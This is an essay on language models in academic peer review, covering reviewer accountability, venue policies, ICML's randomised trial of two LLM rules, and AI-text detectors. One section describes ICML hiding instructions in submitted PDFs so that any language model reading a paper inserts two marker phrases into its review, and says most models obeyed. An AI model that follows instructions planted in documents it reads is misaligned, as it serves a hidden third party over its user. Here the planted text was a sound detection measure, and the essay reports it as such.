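If all four are true, responsibility stays on paper, under the reviewer's name, and fades in practice.

In *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 area chairs and program chairs from leading AI and human-computer interaction conferences between September and November 2025. Thirteen distinguished acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI in reviewing. They generally accepted it for grammar, clarity and organising a reviewer's thoughts, but rejected it for judging novelty, soundness or merit, and especially for recommending acceptance or rejection. They also tied judgement to accountability, because they expect reviewers to stand behind their evaluations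 and explain them.

Eleven of the 14 described reviewing as a responsibility that includes mentoring authors and caring about their work. Several feared that reviewers who rely on AI will feel less accountable for their feedback, even when they edit and approve the final text.

The fourteen interviews are evidence of what chairs fear, but not of how reviewers behave. The researchers recruited some participants through others, and most were in the United States. A separate set of 448 social media posts, found by keyword, gives the interview findings some backing. About 22% drew a similar line between support and judgement, and 17% described reviewing as a professional obligation.

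Some reviewers already hold authors to the same standard. The *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (Hullman and Siddiq, 2026) invites reviewers to turn down papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. It argues that peer review assumes authors chose their claims deliberately and are prepared to defend them. Authors could fairly expect reviewers to do the same for the claims in their reviews.

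### Whether anonymous reviewers were ever accountable

A sceptic can reply that reviewers were never accountable, so language models can't make them less so. Authors don't know who reviewed their paper, most journals never publish the reviews, and careless reviewers rarely face consequences. Most ICLR reviewers didn't respond after authors replied to their reviews. One chair whom Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed pointed out that human reviews are sometimes short and poor too.

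Reviewers answer very little to authors, but they are also accountable to the chair, who knows their names, can ask them questions, can give a weak review less weight and can stop inviting its writer. A reviewer who has read the paper but doesn't reply to authors could still answer the chair's questions, whereas one who pasted in a language model's review without reading the paper would have to read it first.

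Chairs have also lost a way to spot careless reviews without asking anyone. One interviewee said that a long review used to show that the reviewer had been thorough, but that long reviews are now easy to produce. Reviewers weren't strictly accountable before language models, so losing this signal is a better reason for concern than losing accountability.

If accountability was already weak, venues could strengthen it without finding out who used a chatbot. Chakravorti and colleagues recommend that chairs judge a review by its quality instead of guessing at its origin. When a review is vague or unfounded, the chair should request a revision, find another reviewer or give the review less weight, whether a person or a model wrote it. They also suggest requiring reviewers to cite the relevant section of the manuscript for each major criticism. That would make it harder to submit a review without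 opening the paper, although current models can supply section numbers too.

### Whether signing is enough

A venue could declare, as ICML does, that whoever submits a review is responsible for every word of it. People are often responsible for things they didn't make. An editor, for example, is responsible for a rejection letter that quotes three referees, but isn't expected to have written their reports.

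Holding reviewers responsible for the reviews they sign lets a venue penalize a false claim without knowing how it got into the review, and the threat of a penalty gives reviewers a reason to check. The rule works less well for explanations, because signing a review doesn't give the reviewer reasons for its judgments. An editor can defend a rejection because they have read and weighed the reports, but a reviewer who pastes in a review without carefully reading it or the paper can't defend it in the same way.

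A reviewer could still read the paper properly after the authors object, and then defend or withdraw the review. But by then the chair and the other reviewers have seen the score, and it may have influenced them. If an editor has already rejected the paper, the authors may never get to object.

#### What people feel about text they did not write

Signing might still work if people felt bound by whatever they signed. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. In July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves and used drafts from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for the other three. They could change up to 30 words in one draft, chose another from three options, and accepted the last unchanged. They then posted all four on a website with a field for the author's name.

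Participants were asked whom each text should belong to, and they placed all three kinds of AI postcard much closer to the AI than the postcard they had written themselves. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the author field, and most of the rest gave their own names.

Editing the generated draft gave participants a stronger sense of control than accepting it unchanged, but it did not significantly change whose text they thought it was. A reviewer who adjusts a few sentences of a generated review may therefore feel little more ownership of it than one who pastes it whole. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites evidence that people regain some feeling of ownership when they have to contribute more, for example by writing longer prompts. On that evidence, a reviewer who uses a model to turn two pages of notes into prose would probably feel more responsible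 for the review than one who uploads the paper's PDF.

But a postcard is a poor model of a review, because its writer has no duty to judge anyone fairly and nobody asks them to justify it afterwards. Someone can also feel responsible for a text without feeling that they wrote it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) describes a programming study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, also with 30 participants. As AI contributed more of the code, participants felt less ownership of it and gave the AI more credit, but their willingness to answer for working systems built with that code stayed fairly stable.

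This is evidence against the claim that responsibility fades as a person writes less of the text. But when code fails, someone notices and the programmer has to fix it, while often only a paper's authors notice that a review is wrong, and they don't know whom to ask. That difference probably matters. The closest evidence for reviewers is ICML's survey, in which some LLM users said they would hesitate to stand behind everything they had submitted.

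#### How much checking costs

A reviewer can justifiably sign a judgement they didn't form if they check it first. Matthias describes a problem with this kind of checking in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. If an expert verified every diagnosis, it would be clear who was responsible, but if there were an expert for every machine, nobody would need the machine.

The difficulty is smaller in reviewing, because checking a criticism is often much quicker than finding it. If a model flags a dropped minus sign in an equation on page 7, a competent reviewer can confirm it in a minute or two. To check a claim that nobody has tried the method before, the reviewer has to know the field or search it. Using a model and checking its output can therefore save time and preserve accountability for errors, but it saves much less time on judging whether the work is new or important.

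### Whether records or chairs can fill the gap

Some see machine reviewing as easier to audit than human reviewing. A venue that runs its own system can store the prompt, the model version and every intermediate step, whereas nobody can inspect a human reviewer's thinking. If authors complain, the organisers can check the record.

This advantage doesn't extend to the chatbots that reviewers use through their own accounts. Hosseini and Horbach concede that, without special technology such as watermarks, venues could hardly verify what reviewers report about their chatbot use, because people can edit the generated text.

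Even a complete record shows only what the model received and wrote, not why it wrote it or whether the criticism is sound. If the chair asks the model to justify a score, it will write a new explanation that may not match what produced the score. The answer may also depend on when the chair asks. In December 2022, Hosseini and Horbach asked ChatGPT for a cynical review of an early COVID-19 paper, and it attacked the credibility of Chinese research in general. Three weeks later, it answered the same request by advising against cynical reviews and listing some possible limitations. A venue can avoid such changes by using one version of the model for the whole review period, but a reviewer using a public chatbot usually can't.

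The chair is accountable for the recommendation and can ignore a bad review, but that doesn't solve the problem. An ICML area chair handles about fourteen papers and can't read them all as closely as a reviewer should, so the chair needs the reviews for information the chair hasn't had time to find.

Language models also make the chair's job harder. An interviewee in a senior role told Chakravorti and colleagues that chairs already had to make sure reviews were good, polite and collegial, and now also had to make sure a model had not written them. Generated reviews are usually polite, so politeness doesn't help tell them apart. If reviewers stop answering for their reviews, the duty passes to the chair, who knows less about each paper.

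### Two identical reviews

Suppose two reviewers submit the same 400-word review and score. One spent four hours on the paper and wrote every sentence, while the other uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer. The reviews are equally accurate and equally useful as a list of faults, so someone who cares only about the text has no reason to prefer either.

If the authors reply that a criticism rests on a misreading, a reviewer who wrote the criticism can explain what led to it and whether the reply changes anything. A reviewer who pasted it from a chatbot without reading the paper can only read the paper for the first time or give the reply to the chatbot. The chair also learns less from the pasted review if another reviewer has used the same model, because the two reviews then look like independent opinions when they are not.

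Suppose a reviewer generates a review with a language model, then reads the paper and confirms each criticism. This reviewer can answer the authors almost as well as one who wrote the review personally, so who typed the words matters very little. But checking the criticisms doesn't reveal faults the model missed. The score depends on those faults too, so the reviewer can defend it only after also reading the paper for faults that aren't in the review.

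A chair who reads only the text can't tell the three reviews apart, and a detector might flag both the pasted review and the checked one.

### A false criticism taken from a chatbot

One chair told Chakravorti and colleagues about a review of the chair's own paper on family studies. The review recommended rejection and described the paper as being about children with ADHD, which the paper never mentions. The chair suspected that a language model had invented the detail. Nobody knows whether it did, and a tired human reviewer could also have confused two papers.

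Which of these happened makes little difference to accountability, because the reviewer signed a false statement that anyone who had read the paper would have caught. Medical journal editors have also warned reviewers, in guidelines that Bozkurt quotes, that AI output can sound authoritative while being "incorrect, incomplete, or biased". A reviewer who chose to use the tool and didn't read the paper had enough control to deserve the blame.

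Even when a rule makes the reviewer fully responsible, authors may not get an error in a review corrected. Chakravorti and colleagues report that interviewees worried most about junior authors, who have less power to contest an unfair review and may take a wrong criticism to heart. The rule does little for them unless someone at the venue reads their complaint and acts on it.

Venues also tend to punish the use of forbidden tools rather than careless judgement. ICML rejected about 500 papers in 2026 over breaches of its ban on language models. A reviewer who invents a false criticism without a language model usually faces no comparable penalty.

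### When the blame falls on the wrong person

Holding the nearest person responsible isn't always fair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. That person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

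Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging pipe that set off the accident, and investigators later found serious faults in the design of the control room.

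The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They reacted wrongly, and news reports focused on their mistakes, although the manufacturer had already begun to replace that type of sensor. Elish notes that US regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now shares much of the control.

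Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known about the error, and by the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had already implicated the manufacturer. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely right after a highly publicised accident, when the operator knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

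A reviewer who secretly uses a chatbot doesn't fit this description, because nothing prevented them from reading the paper. It fits better when a venue gives reviewers or chairs an AI summary or review, leaves them too little time to check it, and tells them that they remain fully responsible. The venue then controls the tool and the workload, but the reviewer or chair takes the blame for a mistake.

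Vague rules can leave individual reviewers to decide what is allowed. Nine of the 14 chairs Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed described a lack of clear, enforceable policies on AI in reviewing. One explained that a firm policy might turn out to be wrong, so "nobody really wants to be the one making that definitive decision". Junior reviewers face the most pressure to accept review requests and have the least guidance.

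However, most reviewing errors attract no publicity, and venues rarely name the reviewer. Blame for a scandal over an AI-assisted decision would more likely fall on an editor or a program chair, whose names are public. Elish's remedy is to match responsibility to control, not to avoid automation, which has made flying much safer. In peer review, organisers would answer for the tools they provide and the deadlines they set, and reviewers would answer for how they use the tools.

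### A chair who lets a model summarise

Hosseini and Horbach thought in 2023 that summarising reviews and writing decision letters was an obvious job for a language model, since editors arguably contribute little original work at this stage. The chairs interviewed two years later were more worried. One considered AI use especially risky in meta-reviews, because they should reflect expert judgement.

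An associate professor had seen a problem at AAAI, which used AI to help draft meta-reviews from the reviewers' discussion. The chair thought one of the reviews was terrible but had no way to tell the system to disregard it, and the model gave all the reviews roughly equal weight.

If the chair has read the reviews, decided which ones to trust and reached a recommendation, a model that writes the letter is doing clerical work, and Hosseini and Horbach are right. If the chair reads only the model's summary, the summary has already determined how much each review counts, which is the chair's main job. The chair could then defend the recommendation only by pointing to the summary. A rule about who drafts the letter would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same kind of letter.

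### An official AI review that nobody signs

When a venue commissions an AI review, there may be no reviewer to hold responsible. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. We normally blame a machine's operator if it worked as its maker specified, and the maker if it didn't. Matthias argues that we can't assign blame this way when a machine keeps learning, because nobody can fully specify or predict what it will do. For example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour, though the operator gave no such command and the maker could not have foreseen it.

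A responsibility gap arises when nobody can justly take the blame. Elish suggests that people close to the machine often absorb the blame in these cases, which creates a moral crumple zone, where blame falls on someone who had little control.

The model behind an official AI review doesn't have to learn during the conference, so organisers can test it beforehand, as AAAI did by planting errors in old papers. That gives them more control than the maker of Matthias's lift has. But a test result is an average, so it can show how many planted flaws the system finds but not which authors will receive a false criticism. Matthias likewise notes that good statistics for a lift don't guarantee against errors in a particular case.

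Matthias's argument also assumes that society can't realistically do without such machines. Conferences can do without AI reviews, and those that use them can decide how much weight to give them. The organisers choose the model, write its instructions and decide who sees the output, so they can explain and correct those choices. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. A conference could do something similar by guaranteeing a new human review to any author who shows that a false AI criticism affected the decision.

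AAAI's pilot gave authors no chance to contest false criticisms in the AI review if their papers were rejected in the first phase.

An unsigned review does less harm if people treat it like the output of plagiarism software and check it before acting on it. A chair who repeats one of its criticisms in a rejection then becomes responsible for defending that criticism. One interviewee suggested a similar role for AI, as a third reviewer that gives comments but no ratings. This arrangement fails if the AI review sways people who never repeat its points, because nobody can trace that influence. Some AAAI committee members and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and it may have influenced others without their noticing.

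An official AI review is still more honest than one copied from a language model and submitted under a person's name. Authors and chairs know that no human has vouched for the official review, so they can decide how far to trust it.

### Whether handing over judgement is wrong in itself

Many chairs would object to letting a language model decide on papers even if it judged them better than human reviewers on every measure. Chakravorti and colleagues found that interviewees defended their limits on professional as well as technical grounds, and the professional grounds don't depend on what models can do. The technical grounds are quickly becoming outdated. One chair said that language models couldn't handle technical details properly, but later comparisons found them about as good as strong human reviewers at spotting errors.

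The best case for them starts with authors, who can lose a job over a rejection and can reasonably want reasons from somebody who weighed the work, could have decided otherwise and will answer for the decision. Hosseini and Horbach add that peer review gets its legitimacy from being done by peers, who have the relevant expertise and belong to the scientific community. By reviewing each other, researchers settle what their field counts as good work. A model might have the expertise, but it is not a member of the community and has no career or reputation at stake.

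Defenders of delegation can answer that authors also deserve a correct decision. A junior researcher whose sound paper is rejected because a reviewer misread it gains little from the reviewer being accountable, particularly when the reviewer is anonymous and nobody follows up. If a model would have read the paper correctly, insisting on a human reviewer has harmed the author. A community can also take responsibility collectively, by choosing the model openly, setting its criteria and hearing appeals.

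This answer is convincing for questions of fact. Whether a proof contains an error doesn't depend on who finds it, and a field that refused a more reliable method of checking proofs would be serving its reviewers more than its authors. The answer is much less convincing for judging whether a result matters. That depends partly on what researchers in the field want to know, and a model that predicts their verdict from past papers and reviews would reflect what they used to care about. Hosseini and Horbach argued in 2023 that language models are necessarily conservative for this reason. Today's models can generate arguments for an unfashionable idea when asked, but researchers would still have to decide whether they found those arguments persuasive.

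Researchers also learn to judge papers by reviewing them, as Hosseini and Horbach point out, and it is unclear how newcomers would acquire the skill if software did the work. One interviewee, a postdoctoral researcher, said that first-year PhD students used to review under guidance, but that there are now too many papers for that kind of supervision. Handing reviews to a model would take away much of the remaining practice, and fewer and fewer people in the field would be able to notice the model's mistakes, even if the model were excellent.

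## Rules on reviewers' use of language models and a trial of two of them

Venues agree that reviewers are responsible for their reviews but disagree about which uses of language models are consistent with that responsibility. Some ban models outright, some allow help with wording or background reading, and some allow most uses if reviewers disclose them. ICML adopted two rules for its 2026 conference and randomly divided some of its papers and reviewers between them, which makes it possible to measure the rules' effects.

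### Bans, limited help and disclosure

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the reviewer policies of 63 highly ranked AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals and sorted them into four types.

| Policy for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI use | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing system | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
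| No policy found | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Fichtl and colleagues link medical journals' strictness to the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which most of these journals follow. The committee added a section on AI in January 2026 but didn't ask for a ban, so journals that forbid AI altogether go further than it recommends. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI, keep the manuscript confidential, and tell the journal if they used AI.

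Rules on AI in peer review seem to have spread quickly among publishers. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only two of ten publishers mentioned the subject. A 2025 survey of publishers including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley found that most forbade reviewers to write reports with AI.

Two large computer vision conferences, CVPR and ECCV, banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2026. More often, conferences allow limited help, but the limits vary. CHI's *Guide to Reviewing Papers* for 2027 allows reviewers to edit and proofread with AI tools, but prohibits sharing unpublished papers with any tool that might compromise confidentiality. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, allows fluency checks without encouraging them. In 2025, NeurIPS let reviewers ask a model about unfamiliar concepts. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-processing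 conferences, permits tools that help check proofs.

Other venues rely on disclosure. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, lets reviewers use AI as an assistant if they evaluate the paper themselves, verify any AI analysis they rely on, and state the nature and extent of their use. In 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose every use of an LLM, even a cosmetic one.

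ICLR's rule for 2027 is much more demanding. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who generates or edits any part of a review with an LLM to submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the review. If the final review differs substantially from the original assessment, or if a model wrote the "original", ICLR treats that as misrepresentation and may reject all the reviewer's papers. The policy also suggests that reviewers skip the model and submit their own text.

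This gives the organisers evidence of what the reviewer thought before using the model, which a signature doesn't provide. But it depends on reviewers admitting that they used one. A reviewer who pastes in a generated review without disclosing it has no extra forms to fill in, while an honest reviewer who wants help with English has to hand over a draft and a chat log.

### The confidentiality reason for bans

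ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* describes a submitted manuscript as the authors' private property and warns that early disclosure could harm them. A reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot gives a copy to a company that may store it or train future models on it. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that editors and publishers, like reviewers, should not upload a manuscript to a system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree.

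For confidentiality reasons, the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) bans any use of LLMs to help with reviews. Its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* notes that even a draft review reveals what is in the paper, so polishing the draft with a public chatbot can leak unpublished work. Reviewers must also destroy their copies of submissions afterwards, which is hard to enforce once a reviewer has given one to a chatbot.

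Confidentiality is a good reason to ban some tools but a weak reason to ban all tools, because a model running on the reviewer's own computer doesn't send the paper anywhere. ICML's permissive rule allowed reviewers to give papers to "privacy-compliant" models, meaning tools that don't train on users' data and limit how long they keep it. These included institutional subscriptions, self-hosted models and consumer accounts whose owners had opted out of training. The organisers conceded that this definition was oversimplified.

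It is also hard to check. In the ICML survey, reviewers specified the type of access for 333 of the tools they had used. Kim and colleagues report that 59.2% of these were standard versions, 16.2% were enterprise or university versions and 7.2% were free. A standard account might comply or not, depending on a setting that only its owner can see.

FAccT regards peer review as a dialogue between reviewers and authors, and considers that a reviewer who lets a model write the review breaks an implicit contract. This objection would apply even if every tool were private. Publishers cite accountability as well as confidentiality. As private models become more common, bans will have to rest more on accountability and the implicit contract.

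### Tools that the venue runs

A venue that provides its own tool can choose one that protects manuscripts. AAAI's official AI reviews are the best-known example. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research is deploying an AI reviewer that assesses only soundness. EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, is testing several AI reviewing systems but shows their reviews only to authors, after the authors have responded to the human reviewers.

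CHI 2027 uses automation for administrative work instead. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the conference's organisers list tools that check whether submissions are complete, match papers to reviewers and chairs, and support decisions to reject papers without full review. They considered a fourth tool, which would assess papers against a rubric, but are not using it this year. No AI system decides whether CHI accepts a paper.

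Cox and colleagues argue that people and software miss different things. They note that GPTZero found references to apparently non-existent publications in papers that had already passed human review at NeurIPS and ICLR. But they think that promising a "human in the loop" is not enough, and that organisers should explain what a tool produces, who sees it, what that person should do with it, and what happens when the person and the tool disagree. That is sensible, because a chair who sees a warning with no instructions might ignore it or defer to it.

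Researchers are divided about official AI reviews. Kim and colleagues asked about a pilot at ICML. Of the 1,457 people who answered, 31.7% supported an optional service for authors, 22.2% wanted AI reviews for every paper, 29.9% opposed the idea, and the rest were unsure.

### How ICML tested two rules

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers surveyed past reviewers and found them divided, so they offered two policies:

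- **Conservative policy:** reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage. The only exceptions were incidental uses in tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
- **Permissive policy:** reviewers could use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews. They could not ask it to judge the paper, identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review.

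For 7,041 main-track papers (29.4%), the authors required the conservative policy, which meant they had to be willing to review under it themselves. For the other 16,877, they accepted either policy. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% were happy with either. Each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers.

Authors and reviewers had partly chosen which policy they were under, so comparing all papers under one policy with all those under the other would have been misleading. Kim and colleagues instead ran two randomised comparisons without overriding anyone's stated preference.

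To compare papers, the researchers took the 16,877 submissions whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban, leaving the other 15,191 under the permissive rule. To compare reviewers, they took flexible reviewers whose papers all allowed LLM use and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. They then looked at the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, so that differences between papers could not affect the result.

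| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers under the permissive rule | Difference between reviewers of the same paper (permissive minus ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chair's rating of the review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 |

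The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive rule. In the comparison of papers, area chairs rated the permissive group's reviews 0.08 points higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length, so area chairs may simply have liked longer reviews. The comparison of reviewers showed no advantage.

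### What a null result can show

The trial measured the effect of giving reviewers one rule instead of the other, not the effect of using a language model, since people in both groups used one. Among the randomised reviewers, the Pangram detector classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive rule. By this measure, the choice of rule changed only about 13 reviews in every 100.

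That limits how large an effect the trial could have noticed. If the rule influences scores only by changing how many reviewers use an LLM, then

effect of the rule = change in the share of reviews with LLM use × effect of LLM use on the score

The comparison of reviewers is consistent with the rule shifting scores by up to about 0.07 points in either direction. If LLM use differed by 13 percentage points between the two rules, using an LLM could have changed a score by up to 0.07 / 0.13, or about 0.5 points, without the trial detecting it. That is a large effect on a six-point scale, and larger than the leniency that observational studies found in LLM-assisted reviews. If LLM use differed by as much as the survey suggests (22.5% under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive rule), the limit falls to 0.07 / 0.69, or about 0.1 points.

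The truth is probably between these figures. Pangram can't detect a reviewer who only asked a model to explain the paper, so it understates the difference. The survey respondents were volunteers, and most had not been in the randomised groups.

The comparison of papers is also weaker because papers under the permissive rule could still get reviewers working under the ban. By a rough calculation from the published totals, these reviewers wrote about a third of those papers' reviews. Kim and colleagues found similar outcomes whatever the proportion of such reviewers, which is reassuring, but they did not randomise that proportion.

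Both policies forbade generated reviews, so the trial is also weak evidence about such reviews. Its averages could hide a bias against a small group of papers, such as those on one topic.

Judging by the trial, a conference choosing between these two policies can expect nearly the same acceptances and scores under either. A ban is unlikely to make reviews much worse, and allowing limited help is unlikely to raise scores noticeably. These results would not necessarily hold if reviewers obeyed the ban.

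### Who broke the rules and why

Among the surveyed reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule (155 of 425) reported at least one forbidden use. Correcting for the overrepresentation of prize-winning reviewers among the respondents barely changed these figures. Pangram classified 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, which suggests that breaches were more widespread than the survey found.

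The most common forbidden use under the permissive rule was brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases, which 24.2% of reviewers reported. Many also used models in ways the rule didn't mention, with 40.7% asking a model to check the paper's technical correctness and 22.8% having it expand their notes into full text. Checking a proof could count as either understanding the paper or judging it, so even a conscientious reviewer could easily misread the rule.

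The main reasons respondents gave for inappropriate or borderline use included uncertainty about the limits, workload and time pressure. Although the reviewing website displayed the policy beside every assigned paper, 124 respondents (9.7%) said they were unsure which policy had applied to them. The survey took place two months later, so some had probably forgotten, and others may have preferred not to say.

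The ban did deter many reviewers. Of the 609 who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Others wanted to reach their own judgement, distrusted the models, or thought that peers should do peer review no matter how good the models became.

Reviewers who broke a rule did not necessarily feel detached from their reviews. Among LLM users under either policy, 68.6% said the model had not changed their sense of ownership, 20.3% felt more ownership and 11.1% felt less. While 17.4% would hesitate over at least a few of their claims, 41.6% would stand behind even the minor details. One respondent with doubts did not feel they "completely own" their review.

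These answers depend on what people mean by ownership. Some respondents thought the reviewer had to do the critical analysis, while others thought it was enough to be able to defend every claim. A reviewer who checked and accepted a model's criticisms would own the review only in the second sense. Self-assessment is also an unreliable guide to quality. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers' confidence did not correlate with the quality of their reviews.

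### Marked papers and 497 rejections

ICML's organisers hid instructions in the PDFs they sent to reviewers. People reading the paper would not see the instructions, which told any language model given the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers chose each paper's pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. They did not use an AI-text detector to punish anyone.

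Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was about 1 in 10,000.

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM, and ICML deleted those reviews. For 51 people, more than half of their reviews were flagged, so ICML deleted their other reviews too and removed these 51 people from the reviewer pool. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 submissions linked to them.

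Only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban failed the test, far fewer than the survey or Pangram would suggest. The test mostly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer without reading it closely. It misses anyone who gives the model only their own draft, and a model may ignore the hidden text, although most models the organisers tried followed it more than 80% of the time. Under the permissive rule, where ICML took no action, the test flagged 2.9% of reviews. The ban may therefore have halved this careless use, although people who dislike LLMs were also more likely to choose the ban.

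The rejections also hurt co-authors, who could not supervise a colleague's reviewing. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* page warns that breaking the LLM policy can lead to the rejection of all a reviewer's submissions, whatever the papers' merit. The organisers could reasonably defend the penalty because nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban, and reciprocal reviewing makes a submission conditional on someone doing the reviewing properly. But the penalty applied only to reviewers caught by one test, and the organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews.

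### When a detector accuses the wrong person

Hidden instructions prove that a model read the paper. Detectors estimate from a review's wording whether a model was involved, which is much harder when a rule allows polishing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* tested five detectors on its collection of 50,156 reviews, which include untouched human reviews (all from 2017 or earlier), human reviews that a model had only polished, and fully generated reviews.

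The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, identified 98.3% and 95.8% of the reviews that a model had written from the paper. Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. But they labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the human reviews that a model had polished as AI-written rather than mixed. Saha and colleagues checked the detectors' mistakes by hand and confirmed that the models had not added any technical content.

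A 3% error rate produces many false accusations at a large conference. Suppose a conference receives 75,000 reviews, about as many as NeurIPS in 2025. If 7,500 were fully generated and 30,000 were human reviews polished by a model (both shares are invented), a detector with Pangram's error rates would correctly flag about 7,370 generated reviews and wrongly flag 930 polished ones, so one accusation in nine would be false.

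The risk of a false flag also depends on which chatbot a reviewer uses. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, an open-weight model. Translating a review with an LLM led to similar errors. Reviewers can also break a polishing-only rule without meaning to. When the researchers attached the paper or didn't tell the model to preserve the content, it sometimes added new points to the review, and the detector flagged those reviews more often.

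Reviews that a model had expanded from a person's key points are harder to classify. Pangram labelled 92.6% of them as AI and only 5.8% as mixed, although a person had supplied the main judgements. Saha and colleagues therefore think that Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, may have included many partly human reviews in its estimate that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated.

A complete ban has the opposite problem, because it forbids polishing and detectors mostly miss it. Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so the ICML reviews that it classed as human-written under the ban could include many polished ones. Those it didn't class as human probably had substantial help from a model, because it didn't flag any untouched human reviews in this test. However, the detectors may have seen those old reviews during training, which would make them look more accurate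 than they are.

Other methods did not solve the problem. The best open-source detector caught only about 70% of reviews fully generated by newer models. Classifiers that the researchers trained on peer reviews worked well for models in their training data, but organisers can't know in advance which models reviewers will use. One classifier wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews polished by a model that was not in its training data.

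### Banning the tool or judging the review

ICML respondents who commented on future policies were mainly concerned about enforcement. Many thought no conference could stop reviewers from giving papers to a model, and several called the hidden-instruction test "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. They proposed that conferences punish bad reviews, whatever tools the reviewer used.

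ICLR took roughly this approach in 2026. It threatened to reject the papers of people who posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references. It used detectors only to flag reviews for area chairs to examine. This makes a detector's mistakes much less harmful, because an area chair who reads a polished review that was wrongly flagged should clear it.

Judging reviews only by their text requires someone to read them closely. A false claim is fairly easy to prove, but a generic review without errors is harder to fault, even if its signer never opened the paper. A chair who judges reviews one at a time will miss errors shared by reviewers who consulted the same model. Judging only the text also makes no attempt to trace a judgement back to a person, and *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about the ICML rejections, argues that peer review breaks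 down when nobody can do so.

Defenders of a complete ban say any permitted use will gradually expand. One respondent thought allowing some uses would encourage people to be lazy and do the whole review with a model. A complete ban also makes a detector that rarely flags unaided writing more usable, because organisers don't need to distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram still labelled 92.8% of generated reviews as AI or mixed after a paraphrasing tool had reworded them.

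Opponents reply that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". ICML's experience partly supports them, since reviewers who obeyed the ban gave up help with English and most of those who broke it faced no penalty. But 61.7% of non-users cited the policy, so a rule can work without much enforcement because many people follow it anyway.

The trial makes it hard to argue that a ban improves decisions. A better argument for one is that authors should have a say in who or what reads their work. Nearly three in ten ICML papers came from authors who insisted on the ban, even though it bound them as reviewers too. Offering two policies respected their choice without imposing it on everyone else, although many of those authors probably got LLM-assisted reviews anyway.

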